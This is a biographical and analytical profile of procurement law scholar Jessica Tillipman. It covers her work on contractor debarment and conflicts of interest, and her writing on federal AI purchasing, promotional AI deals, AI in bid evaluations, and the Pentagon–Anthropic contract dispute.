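# Jessica Tillipman: a procurement law scholar's career and turn to government purchasing of AI

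## Education, legal practice and work on procurement corruption

Jessica Tillipman is Associate Dean for Government Procurement Law Studies at the George Washington University Law School in Washington, DC. For most of her career, she has studied bribery, fraud, conflicts of interest and company ethics policies that are not followed in practice, all in government procurement, the buying of goods and services by public agencies. She began publishing on artificial intelligence in June 2022. Her GW Law biography now lists the governance of AI in government contracting first among her research areas, ahead of procurement fraud and of anti-corruption and compliance.

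### Training and posts

Tillipman graduated cum laude from Miami University in Oxford, Ohio, in 2000 and received her law degree with honors from George Washington in 2003, according to an older GW Law profile. The earliest entry in GW Law's *Tillipman, Jessica* (2021), a publication list that the school has since kept up to date, is a 2003 article on the breakdown of the federal purchase card program, which gives officials charge cards to make small purchases directly.

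She clerked for Judge Lawrence S. Margolis at the US Court of Federal Claims, whose cases include bid protests, in which losing bidders challenge the award of a contract. At the law firm Jenner & Block, she worked in both the government contracts and white-collar criminal defense groups. The two practices overlap because a company that bribes an official may face prosecution and also lose its access to federal work.

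Tillipman was assistant dean at George Washington University when she testified to the House of Representatives in April 2022. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, also listed her as assistant dean that summer for a session she taught, *Combating Corruption in Government Contracts* (2022). She was associate dean by February 22, 2024, when she was the guest on Federal News Network's *Opportunities in federal procurement law* (2024).

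Two courses take up most of her listed teaching. Formation of Government Contracts, which covers how an agency and a company arrive at a contract, is the school's foundational procurement course, according to *Jessica Tillipman* (2024), a speaker biography from NDIA, a defense industry association. Anti-Corruption and Compliance covers corruption, ethics and the internal controls meant to keep companies within the law. In her written testimony to the House, *McKinsey & Company's Conduct and Conflicts at the Heart of the Opioid Epidemic*, Tillipman (2022) described American anti-corruption law as a patchwork, which she teaches in the second course as an "anti-corruption ecosystem" of oversight, whistleblower protections, debarment, and civil and criminal statutes. These laws aim to ensure clean dealings with officials, fair and open competition, truthful contractors, and integrity throughout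 the supply chain.

In March 2025 the law school marked Women's History Month by featuring women who lead its academic programs. According to a post that Tillipman (2025) shared on Bluesky, she chose the field because she wanted to promote integrity, transparency and accountability in procurement systems.

### How a federal purchase works

The main rulebook for US federal purchasing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Usually, an agency publishes a solicitation describing what it needs, companies compete for the work, and a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign and administer a federal contract, makes the award. The FAR also contains standard clauses for solicitations and contracts, and many government policies apply to companies through those clauses. A four-member council writes the rules. Its members are the government's procurement policy chief and the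 heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), the main civilian purchasing agency. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a comprehensive overhaul of the FAR, so Tillipman's earlier work describes the rules before that overhaul.

The procurement system has several goals that conflict with one another. A March 2025 series by George Washington University's procurement program listed ten, including best value, efficiency, uniformity and risk avoidance. Tillipman warned that risk avoidance is one of the greatest obstacles to innovation in federal procurement.

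One way to lower the burden is commercial buying, in which the government buys what the market already sells, largely on the seller's usual terms. But some safeguards don't apply to these purchases. The FAR, for instance, requires contractors to write a code of business ethics, run a compliance program and set up internal controls. Tillipman pointed out in a footnote to the 2022 testimony that this requirement has an exemption for small businesses and for contracts for commercial products and services.

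Before awarding a contract, an agency must make a responsibility determination, which checks that the company is honest and able enough to hold it. Debarment is broader and excludes a company or person from new federal contracts for a set period. The grounds include a criminal conviction, a civil judgment, or an agency official's own finding that the company committed certain offenses. Exclusion is optional even when such grounds exist, and officials may instead sign an agreement that restricts the company's conduct, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains. The Congressional Research Service (2012) warned that an agency may be breaking administrative law if it finds a company responsible and later excludes it over facts it already knew when it made that finding.

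The False Claims Act imposes triple damages and penalties on those who make false claims for federal money, and it lets whistleblowers sue. Congress passed it after contractors defrauded the government during the Civil War.

### Are some contractors too big to debar?

Tillipman's best-known early argument concerns debarment. In January 2012 the *Fordham Law Review*'s online supplement published *A House of Cards Falls* (Tillipman, 2012), a reply to Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner's article "FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar". The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. According to Tillipman, Stevenson and Wagoner wanted the government to debar large contractors as punishment for breaking that law.

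Tillipman's first objection is that the FAR allows debarment only to protect the government, never to punish past misconduct, so an argument framed around punishment misunderstands what debarment is for. Her second is that the government has outsourced so much that it relies on large contractors for critical functions, and these firms employ thousands of people who did nothing wrong. She calls debarment of such a firm a "corporate death penalty" and argues that imposing it for retribution or deterrence would hurt the country as well as break the rule. She also objects that critics expected contractors alone to avoid misconduct, even though enforcement of the bribery law had touched every industry and any large enough company will eventually have a rogue employee. She concludes in *A House of Cards Falls* that "too big to debar" is "a populist sound bite".

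The month the essay appeared, the Congressional Research Service reported that during 2011 House and Senate committees and the Commission on Wartime Contracting had all examined how agencies exclude contractors, and that Congress had enacted or considered several measures to widen the power to do so. Tillipman returned to the subject in 2013 with an article titled "The Congressional War on Contractors".

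She is right about the law, and the rule has lasted. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, still describes suspension and debarment as administrative measures that agencies may not use as punishment. Even Amey, a critic of the system, accepts this premise and cites the same language in *Testimony of POGO's Scott Amey on Using Suspension and Debarment System Effectively*, given for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He then calls the system "riddled with problems" and says contracts went to companies that were supposed to be excluded.

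But the rule settles less than the essay's tone implies. A firm that paid bribes abroad may well cheat at home, and an official can exclude it for that reason without meaning to punish it. "Death penalty" is also somewhat too strong, since Amey notes that debarment can last up to three years and leaves existing contracts running, though three years without new work could still finish a company that lives on federal contracts. And the practical argument comes close to conceding what Stevenson and Wagoner allege in their title. If the government depends on a contractor too heavily to exclude it, then size does protect that contractor. Tillipman treats sparing such a contractor as a sound judgment about the government's own interest, while a critic would object to the dependence itself.

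### McKinsey, the FDA and the opioid makers

In 2012 Tillipman defended large contractors against two critics who wanted them debarred. In 2022 she went to Congress to ask for better rules on contractors' conflicts of interest. On April 13 of that year, the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform published a report on the consulting firm McKinsey. The committee's announcement, *Committee Releases Report Uncovering Significant Conflicts of Interest at McKinsey & Co* (2022), described evidence that McKinsey consultants, including senior partners, had often worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while also working for opioid manufacturers, which the FDA regulates.

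The hearing took place two weeks later. According to its transcript, *McKinsey & Company's Conduct and Conflicts at the Heart of the Opioid Epidemic* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022), the committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, said that at least 22 consultants had served both sides and that McKinsey had earned $140 million from the FDA since 2008. Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, said that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had paid the firm $86 million. McKinsey had told Purdue's chief executive that its contacts, including the FDA, were a reason to hire it.

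McKinsey apologized for its opioid work but denied having a conflict of interest. Its managing partner, Bob Sternfels, testified that the firm had never served both the FDA and Purdue on opioid matters, and that information the staff report called confidential had been public for more than eight months. McKinsey wrote in its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022) that its FDA contracts concerned "administrative and operational topics", not regulatory decisions or particular drugs.

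Tillipman explained the law on organizational conflicts of interest, which exist when a contractor's other work or access to information may bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Lawyers sort these conflicts into three kinds. A contractor has impaired objectivity when its outside business gives it a financial reason to slant its advice. Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the specifications for a contract it might then bid on. Unequal access to information arises when a company learns something non-public on one contract that helps it win another. Tillipman testified that the McKinsey case was about impaired objectivity.

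Tillipman dismissed doubts about whether the rules covered conflicts between government work and private clients, as well as conflicts between two government contracts. She said that anyone with "a basic understanding of the FAR and access to Google" could see that they did. Her best evidence was an example in the FAR itself, in which a contractor helps a regulator develop a system for evaluating license applications and process them. Under the FAR, that contractor should not advise any of the applicants during the work or for a reasonable time afterwards. She also cited a 1996 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency that rules on many bid protests. The GAO had upheld the Energy Department's exclusion of a bidder whose subcontractor was helping to develop the kind of technology that the department would be deciding whether to fund.

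The licensing example is relevant to McKinsey's defense because designing a process for a regulator is also administrative work, yet the FAR treats it as grounds to keep the contractor away from the regulated companies. Tillipman also quoted a test that helps the firm, under which a conflict is most likely when the outside business relates directly to the subject of the contract and creates a real economic incentive for bias. Whether reorganizing an FDA office met that test depends on what the consultants did there. Tillipman spoke of a "potential" conflict and did not declare McKinsey in breach.

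The defense is weaker on disclosure. The FAR requires contracting officers to identify significant conflicts before award and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate them. But contracting officers cannot see a consulting firm's list of private clients, so they depend on the contractor to disclose conflicts. FDA contracts may therefore include a clause requiring the company to report any facts that might lead a reasonably prudent person to question its impartiality. Under that wording, a firm may have to disclose such facts even if its advice was sound. A firm that fails to disclose can have its contract terminated, or be prosecuted for false statements, debarred, or sued under the False Claims Act. Tillipman cited a 2005 federal court decision that treated a contractor's failure to disclose a conflict as a false claim.

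The other half of her testimony dealt with compliance programs. Sternfels had told the committee that McKinsey had spent more than $600 million in four years on risk, legal and compliance work, and the firm had a written policy on organizational conflicts. Tillipman considers such facts only a start. Compliance officers use the term "paper programs" for those that look strong but change nothing. The Justice Department asks whether a company's program is well designed, has money and authority, and works in practice. Tillipman thinks that an occasional violation proves little, but that systematic disregard by senior leaders is strong evidence of a weak culture.

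Tillipman asked Congress to revive a 2011 effort by the FAR Council to update the conflict-of-interest rules, which had hardly changed since 1984. The council's proposal would have added standard contract clauses in an area where each agency had been writing its own, and would have required contractors to protect all non-public information they encountered in their work. The council left the proposal pending for ten years and withdrew it in March 2021. Tillipman observed that reform in this field tends to come only after a scandal, as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act did after Watergate and the Procurement Integrity Act did after Operation Ill Wind, a Pentagon bribery investigation.

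### The conflicts law and later work

In 2022, after the McKinsey scandal, Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which called for new rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Tillipman edited the *Routledge Handbook of Public Procurement Corruption* (2024) with Sope Williams and wrote its chapter on the United States.

On September 24, 2024, she appeared before Congress again, at a Senate hearing about consultants who advise both the US government and foreign adversaries. The FAR Council had still not issued the new rules, and the committee's chair, Gary Peters, criticized it for the delay, as Government Executive's *Senators debate how to minimize the security risks of federal contractors* (2024) reported. Agencies had committed more than $500 billion to consulting contracts over five years, and the Defense and Homeland Security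 departments accounted for over half of it.

In *Safeguarding the Homeland*, Tillipman (2024) told the senators that vague rules on conflicts of interest were producing two opposite errors. Some contracting officials never considered conflicts. In one 2021 case, an agency investigated only after a losing bidder had protested. Other officials feared protests so much that they excluded companies unnecessarily, which reduced competition for government contracts. She thought the rules' placement made matters worse. They were in the part of the FAR on contractor qualifications, apart from the rules on improper business practices, and some officials had come to treat them as a box to check.

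She wanted clearer definitions, fuller disclosure and better training, but warned against "draconian" reform because rigid rules drive small and new companies out of the federal market. Some conflicts are minor enough for an official to accept as a business risk. She also favored guided judgment over automatic exclusion in her 2012 debarment essay. This approach depends on officials having the training and time to exercise that judgment, and by her own account some lacked the training.

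GW Law lists this testimony under both 2024 and 2025, but there appears to have been only one hearing. The university's 2025 working paper is the September 2024 statement, and the only published record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Safeguarding the Homeland* (2024), has the same date. In 2026 Tillipman testified again, to a House subcommittee, about fraud in the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid.

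The conflict rules were still unfinished in July 2026, when a bipartisan group of senators asked the White House's procurement policy office for a plan to carry out the 2022 law, which was two years overdue, according to Will (2026), in *Senators sound alarm on unaddressed conflicts of interest in government contracting*.

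## From AI as a vetting tool to AI as a corruption risk

Tillipman's first essay on AI was about how it could help officials vet contractors. In June 2022 *The Regulatory Review*, an online legal publication, began *Artificial Intelligence and Procurement* (2022), a series on whether purchasing rules could govern AI and whether AI could improve purchasing. Tillipman wrote in her contribution, *Using AI to Reduce Performance Risk in U.S. Procurement* (2022), that several agencies had used AI to make responsibility determinations more efficient and accurate. In these determinations, officials review a company's certifications, past performance, legal settlements, terminated contracts and any exclusions. The task suits software fairly well because the records are scattered and an official can look up whatever the software finds.

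### The 2024 exchange on human rights

Two years later Tillipman wrote about the purchase of AI itself, in reply to Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu. Hickok has testified to Congress and studied how governments buy AI, and Hu is a former consultant on the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. In *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, Hickok and Hu (2024) described the arrest of Randal Reid, a Black man, by police in Georgia in 2022, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a thief in Louisiana. Reid had never been to Louisiana, and he spent a week in jail. As far as Hickok and Hu knew, the Louisiana sheriff's office had bought the software without assessing its performance or potential for harm.

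Reid had no say in that purchase, and people cannot choose another provider of policing or welfare. Vendors did not have to prove that their products worked in real conditions, and could cite trade secrecy when asked for details. Hickok and Hu wanted agencies to show that AI was the right solution, assess its effects on people, and refuse to buy a system if they could not mitigate the harms they foresaw. They also wanted people to be able to challenge the system's results. They argued that these checks should come before the award because ending a contract is hard. They expected federal rules to spread because states and cities consult them and often buy from the same vendors.

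Tillipman replied that summer in *How to Procure AI Systems That Respect Rights* (2024), a letter to the same magazine, *Issues in Science and Technology*. She supported the aim but said most of the new work would fall to contracting officers, a shrinking and overworked group, and she thought any framework that added to their burden was "doomed to fail". She said more requirements would also deter small and new companies. Hickok and Hu had anticipated this objection and found it hard to imagine successful businesses abandoning such a big market. Tillipman complained that they cited no data, though her letter had none either. She was still right to worry about small firms, because a big market doesn't help a company that cannot afford to enter it.

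She suggested instead that reformers talk to procurement officials, write for their publications and speak at their conferences. That might change what officials look for, but it would not give an agency any right to inspect or test what it buys. By 2026 Tillipman was asking for such rights.

### "Buying Blind"

Tillipman explained the change on the Compliance Podcast Network's *FCPA Compliance Report*, in an episode that George Washington University's trustworthy AI program publicized on April 1, 2026 (GW TAI, 2026). She was first interested in AI as a way to reduce procurement risk. Then she found instances of people exploiting AI, and US rules changed. In her February 2026 essay *Abdicated Judgment*, she points to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which favors speed over new governance duties, and to a 2025 executive order telling agencies to buy commercial products as far as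 practicable.

Her main article on the subject is "Buying Blind: Corruption Risk and the Erosion of Oversight in Federal AI Procurement", for the winter 2026 issue of the *Public Contract Law Journal*. She argues that AI worsens familiar corruption risks and adds new ones that existing oversight is poorly equipped to handle. When an agency accepts a seller's commercial terms, it may get little right to audit the system and less testing and documentation. AI is already hard to inspect, and these terms make it harder. The gaps in the contract then remain while the agency uses the system. Federal policy imposes few other controls, so the safeguards depend on what agencies negotiate. Tillipman calls this regulation by contract and considers it far from adequate.

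A recent local case involved an old kind of corruption carried out with AI. According to the law firm McCarter & English (2026), a city employee in Bellingham used ChatGPT to write requirements for a $2.7 million contract that favored one vendor and excluded another. Better audit rights over ChatGPT would not have stopped this, but they would matter more if an agency used a company's software to rank bids while that company or a partner was bidding. That would be an organizational conflict of interest like the ones Tillipman described to Congress in 2022, except that the bias could be in software the agency had no right to examine.

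Tillipman prioritizes the reforms that are easiest to carry out. She argues that governance does not impede innovation, because lasting use of AI depends on fair markets and trust in institutions. She also warns that change will get much harder as agencies come to depend on their vendors. But her objection from 2024 still applies. Someone has to negotiate the audit rights, run the tests and understand the results, and much of that work would go to the same contracting officers.

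GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, is the best independent evidence on whether agencies understand the AI they buy. The auditors studied 13 purchases at the GSA and the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at these agencies and the Commerce Department all reported trouble getting technical experts, securing data rights, writing requirements, testing systems and predicting costs. They also found traditional purchasing too slow for AI.

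Some of the cases closely match Tillipman's argument. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought AI for disaster planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA also could not share the results of a damage-assessment tool with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights. The GSA bought maintenance software and received a chatbot it had not asked for.

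The GAO found lost rights, weak testing and uncertain costs, but it was not investigating corruption, and the 13 purchases were not a representative sample. Agencies awarded the contracts between September 2018 and February 2025, before the order on commercial buying, so the problems are older than the policy that Tillipman blames for making them worse. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance telling agencies to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in, and encouraging testing before award. Tillipman argues that the GSA undermines this guidance by signing government-wide deals on standard commercial terms.

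The auditors also found agencies getting better at buying AI. Early contracts for Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, lacked requirements to hold vendors accountable. Officials added them later, and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to more. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year. But none of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons systematically, and all four accepted the GAO's recommendation to require it. More safeguards could worsen a delay that Veterans Affairs leaders complained about. They said a contract under the FAR can take two years, by which time the agency is no longer buying innovation.

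### What happens after a one-dollar trial

In March 2026 Tillipman examined the prices of the GSA's AI deals in "Twenty-Five Cent AI: The Hidden Costs of Promotional AI Deals". The GSA made these deals through OneGov, its program for negotiating technology purchases for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that all three branches could get Anthropic's Claude for $1, and its agreement with Google (2025) set a price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini. OpenAI's first deal also set a price of $1. The prices below include the current terms on the GSA's purchasing page, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

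| Company | Promotional price | Terms listed on November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

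Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*. At $20, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $2.4 million a year. Centre Law Group also describes an August 2025 protest against the program by Ask Sage, an AI vendor. Ask Sage alleged, among other things, that very low first-year prices without clear prices for later years could reduce competition.

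Tillipman compares the deals to buying-in, the FAR's term for offering a price below expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss later. While the price is low, employees build the tool into their work, and the agency may lose some of its ability to do that work itself. When the promotion ends, changing vendors means undoing months of habits as well as paying for another license. The vendor knows this, so the agency has less bargaining power. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote, in a passage quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

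She distinguishes this behavioral lock-in from technical lock-in, in which a customer's systems work with only one product. She said in a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. Taking a tool away can also push employees towards unapproved ones. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organizations had not approved.

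The GSA's case for OneGov is that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately. By August 2026 the program had saved about $1.62 billion, $1.4 billion of it through temporary AI discounts, according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026). If the GSA measured those savings against ordinary prices, the same AI access would have cost agencies roughly $1.4 billion without the discounts. Birgit Smeltzer, the GSA official who gave the figures, said prices would eventually rise.

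Tillipman was right that the trial prices from OpenAI and Anthropic would not last. The GSA announced that a new OpenAI agreement would replace the $1 deal on October 1, 2026, with 27 months of half-price access, billed by use. Still, discounts of 40% and 50% for more than two years suggest that the government had some leverage. The GSA also runs USAi, a platform that offers several companies' models, which should make technical lock-in less likely. But a percentage discount does not cap the bill, which rises with use, and agencies formed their habits when extra use was almost free. The GSA warns on its own purchasing page that usage costs can grow quickly.

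Tillipman proposes that contracts set the post-promotion price in advance and that companies publish their long-term terms as a condition of joining OneGov. A month before the first deals were due to end, FedScoop could find no public renewal plan for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The GSA could negotiate both requirements once for all agencies, so they would add little to the work of individual contracting officers. Her other proposals, limiting pilot projects and tracking how dependent an agency has become, would require more from the agencies.

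### The fifty-page evaluation

*Abdicated Judgment*, published on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, concerns the use of AI to choose contractors. Tillipman imagines an understaffed official who must pick a winner on a tight deadline. An AI tool rates the proposals, writes the supporting narrative and recommends an award in a fifty-page report. The official finds no obvious errors and adopts the report as the agency's decision. A losing bidder then protests at the Court of Federal Claims, and the agency has to explain why the winner offered the best value.

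The court applies the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary and capricious decisions. Under *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, an agency must give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts to its choice. FAR 15.308 lets the deciding official use other people's reports, but the decision must represent that official's "independent judgment", and the official must document the reasons for any tradeoffs. Courts have criticized officials who merely "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of proposals.

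In Tillipman's example, the official can repeat the ratings but cannot explain why the tool rated one proposal higher or whether the difference justified a higher price. The vendor controls the system's design and training data and may keep both secret under the license. The agency therefore has a long, detailed record that nobody can defend. The official could fix much of the problem by writing an independent comparison based on the solicitation's criteria, but Tillipman expects time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, to interfere.

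A coherent AI report might still satisfy *State Farm* by providing a rational connection on paper. The official in the example more clearly breached FAR 15.308 by exercising almost no judgment.

Tillipman would allow AI tools in evaluations if their outputs met four conditions:

1. They give reasons that a person can read.
2. They follow the solicitation's evaluation criteria.
3. They link each conclusion to the content of the proposals.
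4. They let evaluators question, revise, supplement or reject them, with more than cosmetic editing.

The official must still make the final comparison independently.

Tillipman acknowledges the obvious objection that officials already rely on evaluation teams without reconstructing their reasoning, and cites a 2019 decision that the deciding official need not duplicate the team's analysis. But an official can question human evaluators, ask them to clarify a rating and send them back to reconsider it. An agency using a proprietary AI system may have neither the contractual right nor the skill to find out how the system evaluated a proposal.

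That answer is only partly convincing. An official can question an AI model too, and although its explanation may not describe how it reached the rating, human evaluators also give their reasons after the fact. None of Tillipman's four conditions requires access to training data, so an official who checked the tool's conclusions against the proposals could probably defend an award even if the vendor kept that data secret. Having time for such checking may matter more than being able to see inside the model.

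Another essay on the Notice & Comment blog argues that agencies generally cannot buy an AI model under the commercial buying rules, use it to write regulations, and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, because the buying rules make it hard to compel disclosure of training data and audit logs. Tillipman, by contrast, thinks vendors can offer enough transparency through their license terms, although agencies often lack the leverage to demand it.

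She also treats summarizing proposals as a manageable use of AI. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how even this could go wrong. In a competition for a contract, a tool summarizes twenty proposals of several hundred pages each. The evaluators still read the proposals and assign the ratings, but a losing bidder argues that the summaries left out key material.

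### Protests over AI evaluations

In July 2026, David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, reported in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that no protest over AI evaluation had reached a decision on the merits. The closest was a case the GAO decided in January 2026. Salient CRGT had alleged that an agency relied on generative AI in place of its evaluators, but the company dropped the argument for lack of evidence.

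The lack of rulings is weak evidence of how often agencies misuse AI, because bidders may never learn that an agency used it. OMB requires civilian agencies to disclose "high-impact" AI in their solicitations. Timm counted more than 50 uses of AI in procurement or administration in the agencies' 2026 inventories, and only one was labeled high-impact. He has no doubt that AI tools for evaluating bids qualify. But the definition covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and an agency can answer that a person made the decision. Agencies also have a legal reason to avoid the label, since using it would mean admitting that AI output was a principal basis for the award, and a losing bidder could quote that admission in a protest under FAR 15.308.

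*Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, from Timm's law firm, Burr & Forman, describes a real solicitation in which the agency planned to use AI to highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks in the proposals. The tool does not save the reports it generates, so a losing bidder would have less evidence to work with than the one in Tillipman's example, where the fifty-page report is on file.

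Government Executive reported in August 2026 that some contractors already allege agencies have relied on AI hallucinations in evaluations. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, spoke at the same event where Smeltzer gave the OneGov figures. He called AI in contract evaluations a "thin red line" for the agency so far, but also a "necessity". NASA spends 85% of its budget through procurement and has begun asking companies how it should use AI to evaluate their bids.

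## The Anthropic dispute and military AI rules set by contract

In early 2026 a dispute over contract terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, brought Tillipman's subject to wide public attention.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's two-year agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The administration accepted those restrictions when it made the award, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026).

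On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language would let the government use a system for any legal purpose, whatever the vendor's own policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel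 it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he made formal on March 3. Officials more typically give that label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed" and had announced amendments by March 2.

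### Waivers, and what vendors may restrict

Tillipman objects to much more in the January memo than its lawful-use language. In *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), she argues that Hegseth presented oversight and speed as a zero-sum choice. He created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive "blockers", including testing, contracting procedures and the security approvals that software needs before it runs on military networks. Oversight then becomes an exception for officials to negotiate. Contracting officers must also give weight to "model objectivity", but the memo contains no method for judging it. Once vendors give up their own restrictions, the government has to manage more of the risk itself, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the workforce that would do so. In February she told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risked trading oversight for speed.

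Some of these blockers should probably be removed. Officials had told GAO auditors that traditional purchasing was too slow for AI, and a board that openly grants waivers would be better than staff quietly skipping steps. The staffing argument is harder to answer, because deciding which tests are safe to skip takes much the same expertise as running them.

Public debate was mostly about whether a company should be able to restrict the military at all. On March 2, Tillipman (2026) replied in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, an article in the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. How much they can restrict it depends on the acquisition pathway, the contract type and the negotiated terms.

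| Pathway | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|
| Commercial buying (FAR Part 12) | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point |
| AI added to an existing software license | Usually the terms of the existing agreement |
| GSA schedule | The terms the GSA negotiated, which agencies can do little to change |
| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | The agency has the most room to tailor terms, but the process is slow |
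| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate, outside the FAR |

According to the article, which Washington Technology also published, the four Pentagon awards of 2025 were other transaction agreements. If so, no FAR rule entitled Anthropic to keep its limits or the Pentagon to remove them, so the two sides had to negotiate.

Tillipman thought the public's concern mattered less than the one she had raised in "Buying Blind", that the government fails to secure protections for itself. She also warned that punishing a company for bargaining hard would teach other companies to accept whatever terms the government proposed, including bad ones. Her account of vendors' rights is correct, but the Pentagon doesn't have to buy on a vendor's terms. Both sides in the later litigation accepted that it could choose another supplier.

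### OpenAI's limit on surveillance

Eight days later, Tillipman (2026) argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, published on the national security site Lawfare, that such terms, even if legitimate, cannot replace public law. Under regulation by contract, the rules for military AI come from agreements that bind only the companies and officials who sign them. Legislators do not debate these agreements, and the parties can change them quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised theirs within days, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and users organized a boycott. Altman announced the new wording by posting an internal memo on X.

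OpenAI's published terms allow the Pentagon to use its system for all lawful purposes. They address the disputed uses by citing existing rules, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The March amendment provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

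The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might reinforce the ban, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published language favors the narrower reading. Under that reading, the ban would not stop an agency from using the system to trace an American's movements with location records bought from a data broker, if Pentagon lawyers considered this lawful. Anthropic had wanted a ban that applied even to surveillance the government considered lawful.

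The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. An analyst might ask the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and also receive a detailed profile of an American relative. Because the analyst didn't set out to monitor the relative, the Pentagon could deny that the surveillance was intentional. Tillipman suggests that the contract either define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or require special handling whenever such results appear.

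OpenAI says the contract also freezes the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not gain new uses by loosening its own rules. Tillipman found only limited support for this claim in the published excerpt. The excerpt cites the January 25, 2023 version of the autonomous weapons directive, but OpenAI has not published the language that would show whether later versions apply.

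The Pentagon will also nearly always be the one applying these words while the system is in use. Tillipman calls the government the first and often only interpreter in the moment. OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but they will agree only as long as the government keeps its current interpretation.

### Late remedies and the safety stack

If OpenAI believed that the Pentagon had broken the terms, its options would depend on the type of agreement. Under a FAR contract, the government can order changes or terminate for its own convenience. A contractor that objects must typically keep working and later seek relief, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act. That process can take months or years, and it's hard to see what damages the Pentagon would owe OpenAI for surveillance of other people.

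The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transaction agreements, so the parties have only the remedies, termination rights and dispute procedures they negotiated. This could leave a company worse off than under the FAR, but remedies need not come late. A company could bargain for the right to suspend service during a dispute or to approve certain uses in advance. The main obstacle is that the Pentagon regards such rights as a veto.

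Termination doesn't help much either, because it withdraws the whole system after the disputed use has already happened. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. The developer may not even hold the relevant contract. Claude ran on classified networks through defense contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System, so a separate agreement between the two companies could determine Anthropic's rights.

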